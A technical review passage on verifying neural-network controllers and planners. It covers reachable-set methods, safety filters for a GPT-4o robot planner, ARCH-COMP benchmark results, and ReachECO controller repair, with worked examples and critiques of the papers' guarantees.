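| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

There were no collisions in any of these settings, but Hafez and colleagues don't give the number of runs. A filter that looked only one step ahead failed to prevent collisions in some cases, even though it required a distance of 0.5 metres from obstacles instead of 0.1. A physical model car, the JetRacer, also reached its target without a collision, in a laboratory where ten cameras tracked its exact position.

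The language model was slower than the check. OpenAI's usage limits allowed at most 1.5 queries per second, so at least 0.67 seconds passed between plans. This limit is not inherent to the method, since a model running on the robot would not have it.

### Whether the theorem covers the robot

The reachable sets contain every possible motion only if the values used for L and δ are large enough, and Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the recordings. Without noise, the steepest change between recorded points can never exceed the true L and may well be smaller. The recordings are also sparse. The robot's motion does not depend on its position, so they need to cover only heading, speed and turning rate, but 600 steps spread evenly over these three give only about eight values of each, with neighbouring headings some 43 degrees apart.

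The margin looks too small, since the algorithm adds Lδ/2 to each side when it should add Lδ, given how δ is defined. Suppose a quantity depends on a single command, and the recorded results at commands 0 and 2 are both 0. Every command in between is within 1 of a recording, so δ is 1. If L is also 1, the true result at command 1 can be almost 1. The fitted model predicts 0 there and has no error at the recorded points, so the margin extends only to 0.5. Doubling the margin would fix this, but it would also make the sets larger and lead to more rejected plans.

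A more serious gap is that the theorem requires the safety layer to process the plan at every step, but the main algorithm does so only when the robot is within a distance d of an obstacle. Farther away, it sends GPT-4o's commands unchecked. The prompt permits speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second, at which the robot travels 0.33 metres between queries. If d were 0.3 metres and each command stayed in force until the next reply, a robot 0.32 metres from a wall could hit it before the next check. The previous safe plan might not help either, because it may date from an earlier part of the journey. Checking every plan would close the gap, as would choosing a d at least as large as the distance travelled between queries plus the stopping distance.

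The experiments therefore support the method as a practical filter, while the theorem applies to a stricter version with known bounds. Livelock is also possible, because each query to GPT-4o is independent and does not include the fact that the safety layer rejected the last plan. If the robot is standing in front of an obstacle, the next prompt is almost the same as the last, and with the low randomness setting that Hafez and colleagues chose, the reply probably is too. They suggest feeding the results of the analysis back to the language model in future work.

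### Switching to a model-based controller

A fallback can also be a second controller that searches for an escape route when one is needed. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated race between two drones, where one must safely overtake the other before a narrow gate. A policy trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone while it is in a region where tests have shown the policy to be reliable. Elsewhere, a model-based controller takes over. It simulates many random command sequences, combines the better ones, and tries to steer the drone back into a reliable region.

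The program finds these regions in two ways. It first tests how far apart trajectories drift when they start close together, and accepts states from which the learned policy succeeds with enough room for this drift. If the drone is outside the resulting region, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates flights from 158 random starts inside it. If any flight fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that start and tries again. When all 158 succeed, the policy may fly the drone anywhere in the ball.

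This guarantee is much weaker than the one proved by induction for a committed plan. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 10 per cent of the starts in such a ball lead to failure, so a region where one flight in twelve fails can still qualify. As with the shields that Brorholt and colleagues built from samples, the percentage applies to randomly drawn starts, and a real race may produce worse ones. Smith and colleagues give no guarantee outside the tested regions.

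In 500 simulated races, the combination nevertheless succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the model-based controller alone, and several controllers with other safety filters. In a separate timing test, the fallback was active in 38 per cent of the time steps. It took 158 milliseconds per decision on a powerful workstation, although the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. The simulation can be paused during this delay, but a real drone would have to keep flying on an old command when it most needs a new one. Agrawal and Panagou's method avoids the delay because the machine has an escape manoeuvre ready before it needs one.

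## Reachable sets that pass through the neural network itself

A shield or a committed fallback makes it unnecessary to analyse the network, but some machines have neither. In those machines, the network's output goes straight to the motors, or the planner's choice takes effect unchecked, so a safety proof has to cover what the network does in every reachable state. The proof is valid for only one set of weights, so these methods suit networks that have finished training. Potok's planner keeps learning during the mission and would need a new proof after every flight.

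### Sample-and-hold

A learned controller usually works by sample-and-hold. At fixed intervals the network reads the state and computes a command, which the machine applies until the next reading. For example, if a point moves according to x′ = u and its controller acts every half second, its position changes from x to x + 0.5u between readings. If the network computes u = −x, the new position is 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves each time.

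For each period, a reachability tool first computes a set that contains every command the network can give for the current set of states. It then follows the differential equation over that period, with the command held constant, to get the next set of states.

For the first calculation, the tool passes bounds through the network layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Intervals are easy to pass through these steps. If a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 3, its total is between −3 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1.

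Intervals lose the link between the state and the command. Suppose x is between 1 and 1.2. Then u is between −1.2 and −1, and adding half of this interval to the interval for x gives 0.4 to 0.7. The true range is 0.5 to 0.6. Reaching 0.7 would require x to be 1.2 while the network responded to a reading of 1.

This error grows with each step. Each half-second step halves the width of the true set but increases the width of the computed set by 50%. After ten steps, the true set is 0.0002 wide and the computed set is 11.5 wide, so the analysis makes a stable controller look unstable.

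### Keeping the link

The remedy is to bound the command by linear functions of the state. If the tool bounds u between −x − 0.02 and −x + 0.02, then the next position is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.01, and its range is 0.49 to 0.61.

Linear bounds can't be exact when a neuron's total input may be positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. For a total input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. A Taylor model represents this as the polynomial 0.5z with an error between 0 and 0.5.

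One could propagate Taylor models through the whole network, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that linear ones are often too loose and higher-order ones require too much computation. The looseness comes from approximating each neuron separately. Suppose the neuron above has output h, two later neurons compute h + 1 and h + 2, and the network subtracts the first from the second, so the result is always 1. The linear Taylor models of the two later neurons each contain an error between 0 and 0.5, and the subtraction treats these errors as independent, so the computed range is 0.5 to 1.5.

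The CROWN method avoids this by working backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, replaces those with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, and continues down to the input. In the example, h gets weight +1 from one path and −1 from the other, so it cancels before CROWN has to approximate it, and the result is exactly 1.

CROWN's lower and upper bounds normally have different slopes, but a Taylor model has only one polynomial. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* therefore makes the two bounds share a slope. This can loosen the bounds a little, but the network's output is then a linear Taylor model again, which the tool can use directly in the flow calculation.

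If the machine's model also advances in discrete steps, the analysis can be simpler. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) combines the network and the machine into a single formula from one state to the next, then bounds the whole formula. In the example, x + 0.5u becomes 0.5x before the tool puts in any numbers. The tool then repeats the calculation from the set it has just found. If it stores that set as a box, the wrapping effect returns.

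### When the network picks from a list

As the state changes, a controller's command changes gradually, but a planner's choice switches abruptly from one option to another. The network scores each option, and the planner takes the one with the highest score. The decision boundary between two options is the set of states where they tie for the highest score. If a reachable set lies across such a boundary, the analysis has to continue with both options.

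To rule out an option, the tool has to show that some other option scores higher everywhere in the set. It should do this by bounding the difference between the two scores rather than each score separately. If one option scores 2x and another 2x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, their ranges overlap almost entirely, but the second option always scores 0.1 higher.

At a boundary, the tool can cut the set in two and give each piece its own option. This is accurate, but the pieces have awkward shapes, as they do at a guard. The tool can instead send the whole set down both branches, which is sound and simple but adds runs that the planner never produces. Either way, the branches multiply with every decision. With nine options each time, ten decisions could lead to about 3.5 billion branches, although most sets touch few boundaries.

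### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend and updates its advice once a second. It is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, which looks up the score of each possible advisory in a large table. According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), replacing such a table with nine small networks reduced storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks gave the correct advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. Because the networks do not always match the table, a safety check of the table does not carry over to them.

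There are nine possible advisories, and the system uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer, who introduced the verification problem in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), explain that this keeps the advice consistent from one second to the next. In a hybrid automaton, the previous advisory is the mode, and a jump every second selects the next mode.

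The early prototype of ACAS Xu, a related system, gives turning advice, and its compressed version consists of 45 neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions and found that the combined system of aircraft and networks was unsafe.

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's edition. In their version, each of the nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. It receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, the own aircraft's climb rate, and the number of seconds until the two pass each other. The pilot responds to the advisory with one of these accelerations, where g is the acceleration of gravity:

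| Advisory | Possible accelerations |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

If an advisory other than "clear of conflict" repeats and the aircraft already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. (Sasaki and colleagues print the rates in feet per second, but 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives them in feet per minute.)

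The own aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds to go. The vertical distance must exceed 100 feet at the end of each of the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

Three choices a second for ten seconds make up to 59,049 sequences. Tools that cannot handle them all may fix one rule. Under the "middle" rule the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and under the "worst" rule the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Three tools produced results, with these times in seconds:

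| Sink rate | Rule | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | middle | safe | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 |
| 22.5 ft/s | middle | safe | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 |
| 25.5 ft/s | middle | unsafe | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| 28.5 ft/s | middle | unsafe | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 19.5 ft/s | worst | safe | 0.118 | 0.269 | – |
| 22.5 ft/s | worst | unsafe | 0.061 | 0.204 | – |
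| 25.5 ft/s | worst | unsafe | 0.042 | 0.030 | – |
| 28.5 ft/s | worst | unsafe | 0.032 | 0.040 | – |

The tools agree on every verdict, but half of the verdicts are violations that no advice from the networks could have prevented. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and initially sinks at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up at g/3 throughout. At 28.5 feet per second, a violation is unavoidable from every starting height.

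At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on the pilot. If the networks call for upward acceleration from the first second, the smallest distance is about 103 feet at 7g/24 and 98 feet at g/4, which is consistent with the verdicts for the two rules.

The original requirement covers every choice by the pilot, so it fails at three of the four sink rates. At 19.5 feet per second it is neither proved nor disproved, because the tools proved it for only two rules for the pilot's choices. The "worst" rule picks the worst choice for only the next second, and a choice that looks harmless now could lead the networks to give worse advice later.

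The experiment also avoids the main difficulty of learned planners. CROWN-Reach confirms at each step that only one advisory is possible, so its analysis never branches. The starting set is only four feet wide, with a single sink rate, and a wider set would be more likely to cross a decision boundary. The ten-second analysis also ends 15 seconds before the aircraft pass each other, so a "safe" verdict doesn't cover the moment of greatest danger.

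### The other benchmarks

The remaining 11 benchmarks have learned controllers instead of planners. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues give no network size:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Network decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 3 × 20 (two of three networks) | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 |
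| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 50 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | – | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 2 s | 20 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 40 |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 10 s | 500 |

The four tools keep the link between state and command in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models for the machine, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, uses CROWN together with intervals or polytopes. In the results, ✓ means that the tool proved the requirement, ✗ that it refuted it, and ? that it reached no verdict. Times are in seconds:

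| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.12 | ✓ 0.49 |
| Cart with arm, ReLU | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 65.6 |
| Cart with arm, sigmoid | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.15 |
| Cart with arm, tanh | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.12 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.65 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
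| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67.3 | – | ✓ 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.39 |
| Airplane | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Attitude control | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✗ 0.92 | ✓ 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | ✓ 33.4 | ✓ 3,466 | – | ? 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | ? 95.0 | – | – | ? 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22.5 | ✓ 32.6 | ✓ 7.6 |
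| Pole on a cart | ✓ 227 (smaller start) | ? 6.5 | – | – |

The results for the single pendulum disagree because immrax models the network as reacting continuously, without sampling and holding. Under this assumption, the pendulum is too slow to reach the required range. immrax's fast proofs on other problems depend on the same assumption, so they don't cover a controller that samples. For attitude control, the results table lists a refutation by immrax, but the text describes a proof.

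CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to prove the requirement for the quadrotor and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. CORA proved it in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting box a hundredth as wide in each of six directions.

The way a network is trained can also affect how long the analysis takes. In the navigation task, a robot has to drive round an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to analyse the standard network, which was trained on individual states, and 2.3 seconds to analyse a robust network of the same size, which was trained on sets of states.

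No tool solved the docking problem, in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft. Sasaki and colleagues blame the limit's nonlinear form. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set also grew out of control. The problem also leaves very little room for error. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities.

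The cart-pole system is difficult because the network acts every 0.02 seconds, and each of its 500 decisions can add an error. CORA could handle it only with the starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its length in each direction, or about 3 per cent of its volume.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as before, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

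None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, though tools that analyse a network by itself can handle far larger ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the docking network. Analysing a classifier typically takes one pass through the network, but a controller's output affects its next input, so the analysis has to carry its errors through every later decision.

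Potok's planner has 448 hidden neurons, fewer than the docking network's 512, so size alone would not rule out passing reachable sets through it. But the planner chooses among many goals, and its input includes a map of the fire. None of the 12 benchmarks combines a learned planner with a learned controller.

### One network per mode

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) makes long missions manageable by dividing them into short ones. The example is a small simulated racing car that must get round a track without touching the walls. The track is 1.5 metres wide and consists of straights and 90- or 120-degree turns, left or right, in any order. The car's only input is a laser scan of 21 distances.

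Each kind of segment is a mode with its own controller, but two trained networks are enough because a left turn mirrors a right turn and the controller for 90-degree turns can also drive straight. A mode predictor made up of six more networks selects the controller. One identifies the segment the car is entering, and the other five each detect when the car has left a particular kind of segment.

The predictor makes mistakes. For example, it can mistake a distant sharp corner for a straight because the scanner reaches only 5 metres. The wrong controller may therefore be active, so the proof covers the complete system, including all the predictor's wrong guesses.

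Every mode has a precondition, a set of states in which the car may enter the segment, and a postcondition, a set of states in which it may leave. The proof has three parts:

1. Every initial state satisfies the precondition of its mode.
2. From every state in a mode's precondition, the car reaches the postcondition without touching a wall.
3. Every state in a postcondition satisfies the precondition of whatever segment comes next.

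Theorem 3.9 then implies that the car is safe on every track made of these segments, however long, and that it always finishes the segment it is on. The induction is like Potok's, except that each step covers one segment instead of one flight and each check includes the networks.

A program finds the conditions by simulation. It starts with small boxes, enlarges them to include the states that simulated runs reach, and aborts if a box would have to contain a state that leads to a crash. The resulting precondition is very narrow, requiring the car to enter 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall, within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at exactly 2.4 metres per second.

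Only the second part of the proof needs reachable sets. Ivanov and colleagues divided the precondition into pieces and obtained these averages:

| Segment | Pieces | Branches per piece | Hours per piece | Hours spent on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.58 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 0.53 |
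| Straight, entry | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Straight, continuation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The total is about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine with every core busy. Some pieces had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

Only about 5 per cent of this time was spent passing sets through the networks. Much of the difficulty comes from the laser scan, because a ray may hit one wall from some states in a set and a different wall from others, and each case needs its own branch. When the controllers received the car's exact position and the correct mode instead of the scan, the 90-degree right turn needed only 24 pieces, each of which took about four minutes to analyse. This took over 3,000 times less computation, even though the car could enter anywhere in a strip 30 centimetres wide.

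Sampling also adds computation. The car travels 24 centimetres in the 0.1 seconds between control actions, so the controller may detect a new segment late. Without this uncertainty, 20 pieces per turn were enough instead of 1,000.

For straights of any length, Ivanov and colleagues used a set of states (position across the track, heading and speed) to which the car keeps returning as it moves forward. Checking one cycle covers all later ones, as with the fixed point that Karimi and colleagues found for their racing car.

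Dividing the task also helped with training. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never completed a lap of the test track, while the separate controllers learned quickly. But the proof assumes exact laser distances and walls that match one of the five shapes. Real scanners are noisy, and modeling the noise would produce still more branches.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyzes the machine and the network separately instead. It first proves which of the machine's actions are safe in each state over unlimited time, then checks that the network always picks one of them. The network's errors can't accumulate because nothing feeds its output back into its input. The paper applies this method to vertical collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, for which an earlier proof had identified safe advisories. Ivanov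 and colleagues point out that a rule specifying which actions the network may pick is difficult to find in general.

### A car that must either go or wait

*Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation in which a single network is unsafe no matter how precisely a tool analyses it. A car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Their paths cross between 4.5 and 14 metres along the turning car's route, and the oncoming car will be there between t = 14 and t = 16 seconds. A good planner goes first if there is enough time and waits otherwise.

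Suppose one network controls the car and its output changes continuously with the state. The car's position at time 15 then depends continuously on where it started. If some starting points put the car past the 14-metre mark at that time and others leave it short of the 4.5-metre mark, then some starting point in between puts it at 10 metres, in the middle of the other car's path.

Liu and colleagues base this argument on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the command can change with the state. Standard networks have a finite L, so nearly identical states get nearly identical commands. To split the runs into a group that goes and a group that waits, the network would have to output quite different commands for some neighbouring states.

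A large L narrows the dangerous band of starting points but doesn't remove it, and it makes the analysis harder. If two states a centimetre apart get accelerations that differ by 2 metres per second squared, L is at least 200. An error of one millimetre in the computed position can then widen the range of accelerations by 0.2 metres per second squared.

Liu and colleagues overstate their argument when they say that more sampling will always reveal a collision for any standard network. A network that always waits is continuous and safe, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Their argument applies to a connected set of starting states in which the network goes from some states and waits from others.

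They trained one such network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and started the car within a 10-centimetre stretch of road. The reachable set overlapped the unsafe set. Simulations confirmed the risk, with collisions appearing as the number of runs increased from a hundred to a million.

Their alternative has two levels. A behaviour planner chooses whether to proceed, yield to the other car or stop before the intersection, and a separate network of the same size carries out each behaviour. The planner's choice can change abruptly, so the runs can split into separate groups.

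The tool lists every behaviour that the behaviour planner might choose anywhere in the current set, computes a reachable set for each, and takes the union. It also divides large sets into cells, computes a few steps for each cell, and joins the results. If the computation fails for a cell, the tool retries with cells half the size.

At a decision boundary, every listed behaviour has to be safe from the same states. For a 30-centimetre stretch of starting positions, the tool couldn't rule out any of the three behaviours. All three were safe, and their reachable sets stayed apart while the other car crossed. This stretch of starting positions was about 4 metres further back than the one for the single network, so the two experiments don't compare the planners from the same states.

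In a second case study, a car joins a motorway near a truck. The analysis of the single network stopped because its errors grew too large. With the two-level planner, the reachable set split into one branch ahead of the truck and one behind it. Both branches stayed more than 19.75 metres from the truck while the car was between 80 and 110 metres along the ramp, which is enough for a safe merge.

These proofs assume that the behaviour planner decides only once, at the beginning. In another version of the left turn, the car keeps improving its forecast of when the other car will arrive, and the planner may switch from one behaviour to another. The reachable set then includes these runs too, and it was much larger, although still safe. Liu and colleagues note that more frequent decisions let the car adapt sooner, but also enlarge the reachable set and make verification more work.

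## What to do when the check fails

When a computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, engineers first try to find out whether the overlap is a real violation or a false alarm. They need a different planner or controller if the violation is real, and a better calculation if it is not.

### Looking for a run that fails

A single run that violates the requirement proves that the system is unsafe. Simulation can find a likely violation but can't prove it, because simulators round numbers and advance in small steps. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the requirement, recomputes it with reachable sets. The set computed from a single starting state contains the true state, so if the whole set lies inside the unsafe set, the true state does too.

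For example, the point that starts at (0.2, −0.2) and flies towards (4, 2) is at (1.85, 0.76) after 0.57 seconds, which is inside the obstacle and at least 4 centimetres from every edge. Any computed set that extends less than 4 centimetres to each side of this point proves the collision.

Random simulation often fails to find a violation that requires a rare sequence of jumps. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, use the failed reachability analysis to guide the search for one. In the tree of computed sets, each path from the initial set to the unsafe set gives a sequence of modes, with limits on where a run can enter each mode and how long it can stay there. The program places a piece of trajectory in each mode, and an optimiser adjusts the pieces to close the gaps between them. If all the gaps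 close, the pieces form one continuous run into the unsafe set.

This method found a violating run in all 19 test problems. Without the limits from the reachable sets, the optimiser succeeded on only 7. But most of the suspicious paths remained unconfirmed. In one problem about an object moving across a grid, the analysis produced 275 suspicious paths, and the search confirmed one of them on the 231st attempt, after about ten hours.

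An unconfirmed path may still be real, because the optimiser can get stuck where every small adjustment makes the gaps larger. In the smallest grid problem, the method confirmed one of two suspicious paths, while the version without the extra limits confirmed both. The program also accepts tiny gaps and checks the invariants only at sampled times, so a cautious engineer would still confirm its runs by computing reachable sets, as CORA does.

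### Making the sets smaller

If no violating run turns up, smaller sets may remove the overlap. One way to get them is to divide the initial set and analyse each piece separately. For the goal (4, 2), if the starting box is divided into quarters, a tight analysis can clear the upper two because all the dangerous starting points are in the lower half. Further division clears more of the lower half but never the dangerous triangle, so the pieces that keep failing show where the problem is.

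Halving the range of every variable gives 4 pieces for the point in the plane and 512 for Potok's drone, which has nine variables. The benefit can also be modest. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports that, for a simulated arm with ten joints, the computed range of the tip's position in one direction was 1.23 without division, 0.98 with 64 pieces and 0.90 with 512. A sample of 100,000 runs covered a range of 0.63, so the true range is between 0.63 and 0.90.

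Shorter time steps can also help, as they did when the point's flight from (0, 0) seemed to touch the obstacle. For linear systems, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses the steps automatically. The user sets a maximum error ε, and the algorithm shortens the steps until the computed set is within ε of the true one. Shrinking the computed set by ε then gives an inner approximation, which contains only reachable states.

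Suppose the computed heights of a machine range from 3 to 5 metres, with an error of at most 0.1 metres. The machine can then certainly reach every height from 3.1 to 4.9 metres:

| Unsafe heights start at | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5.05 m | safe | even the computed set stays below |
| 4.85 m | unsafe | the machine can reach 4.9 m |
| 4.95 m | none yet | the highest point is somewhere between 4.9 and 5 m |

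If the check gives no verdict, the program reduces ε and starts again. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that the program can achieve any ε above zero. Each step adds an error that grows with the square of the step's length, so halving the length doubles the number of steps but still halves the accumulated error.

Each round therefore ends, but the procedure may keep starting new rounds forever. This happens if the machine's highest point is exactly where the unsafe heights start, because the computed set then always overlaps the unsafe heights and the inner approximation never does.

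### What "unknown" means

A tool returns "unknown" when it reaches its limits without finding a proof or a violating run. This result doesn't indicate how likely the system is to be safe. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" both for a double pendulum that two other tools proved safe and for the docking problem that no tool solved.

A shield must treat "unknown" as "unsafe" and reject the planner's goal, because the machine is about to move. An engineer at a desk can treat the two verdicts differently, because another day of computing may be worthwhile after "unknown" but not after a confirmed violation.

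### Why the last action is often too late

If the controller is at fault, its mistake may have happened many steps before the action that led directly into the unsafe set, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Forbidding only that action, an obvious repair, may therefore leave the mistake uncorrected.

One of their test systems is a car that approaches a slower one. Every 0.1 seconds its controller chooses an acceleration. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 metres per second every second, about ten times what real brakes can do. At a closing speed v, the car needs v²/200 metres to avoid a collision. Suppose that it closes in at 50 metres per second and the controller never brakes:

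| Time | Distance | Distance needed | Would full braking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12.8 m | 12.5 m | yes |
| 0.1 s | 7.8 m | 12.5 m | no |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 12.5 m | no |

The collision happens before 0.3 seconds. Changing the last decision, or even the last two, does not prevent it.

### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO, a program by Kresse and colleagues, searches backwards from the violation for the latest decision that can still prevent it. The name comes from "engineering change order", chip designers' term for a small change to a finished circuit.

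The program works only on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take the same action everywhere in a cell. This rules out ordinary neural networks whose output varies continuously. But the action in each cell is known exactly, so the analysis does not have to bound a network's output. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which are trained by gradient descent like neural networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables.

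ReachECO keeps a list of lost states, from which none of the actions it may use can prevent a violation. At first the list contains only the unsafe set. The program then works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes one control period at a time, and cut them at the cell boundaries so that each box has a single action.
2. Stop at any box whose action could lead into the unsafe set during the period or into a lost state at its end.
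3. Look for another action for this box that avoids both.
4. If there is none, go back to the box's predecessor and look for a safe continuation that is one period longer. Every box that can result from an action must have a safe action of its own. Add boxes to the lost states when every action leads there.
5. Store each successful search as a constraint, which lists the safe actions found for every box along the way.
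6. Choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, preferably close to the original actions.
7. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest period that the changes could affect.

In the example, the search starts at 2.8 metres, fails there and at 7.8 metres, and succeeds at 12.8 metres with full braking. The repaired controller brakes in the cell that contains the state at 12.8 metres and in the cells that follow.

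The sixth step can fail because two constraints may need different actions in the same cell. A car might need to steer left if it enters the cell from one side and right if it enters from the other. ReachECO then searches further back for one of the constraints, so that the car avoids the cell on that route.

The program stops when the forward analysis reaches a fixed point or a preset number of periods without finding a problem. If the search gets back to the initial states without finding a solution, it returns "unknown".

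### What the three theorems require

The soundness theorem states that a controller returned by ReachECO is safe in the model for the periods analysed, or forever if the analysis reaches a fixed point. This guarantee depends on the sets containing every reachable state and on the program rechecking everything a repair could affect. It does not depend on the backward search, because a poor repair would fail the next forward check.

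The termination theorem assumes that there are finitely many cells, actions and periods, and that the solver finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists. Each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed. The program may drop an older constraint to resolve a conflict, but only by replacing it with one that begins at an initial state, and it never drops constraints of that kind. Because there are finitely many possible controllers, the process must end. But the theorem gives no useful time limit. With about 6,700 cells, as in the cruise-control example, and 12 choices in each, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

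The completeness theorem states that ReachECO finds a repair if some controller (a choice of actions for the cells) passes the program's own check from every initial box. The theorem requires the search to try every action, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". A weaker version requires only that the search include the actions of one such controller. Neither version covers a controller that is safe but fails the check because the computed reachable sets are too large, so a result of "unknown" does not mean that no repair exists.

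### Three repaired machines

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on cruise control, on spacecraft docking and on a car that drives round two obstacles:

| | Cruise control | Docking | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Controllers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safe test runs before repair | 67–88% | 100%, 100% and 76% | 100% |
| Policy cells | about 6,700 | about 690 million | 40,000 |
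| Cells changed | about 150 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time for repair and proof | 19 s | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |

For cruise control, the proof covers unlimited time and about 96 per cent of the safe starting states in which the cars are less than 100 metres apart and getting closer. The time in the table is for a search that was given only the unsafe set and tried only full braking. When the program was given all the lost states in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed fewer cells. The average reward then rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Avoided collisions, at a penalty of 2,000 each, account for about a third of this rise.

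The list of lost states makes the repair much faster. On a smaller starting region with 11 possible actions, the repair took 163 seconds without the list, 29 seconds when the program built the list as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the complete list from the start.

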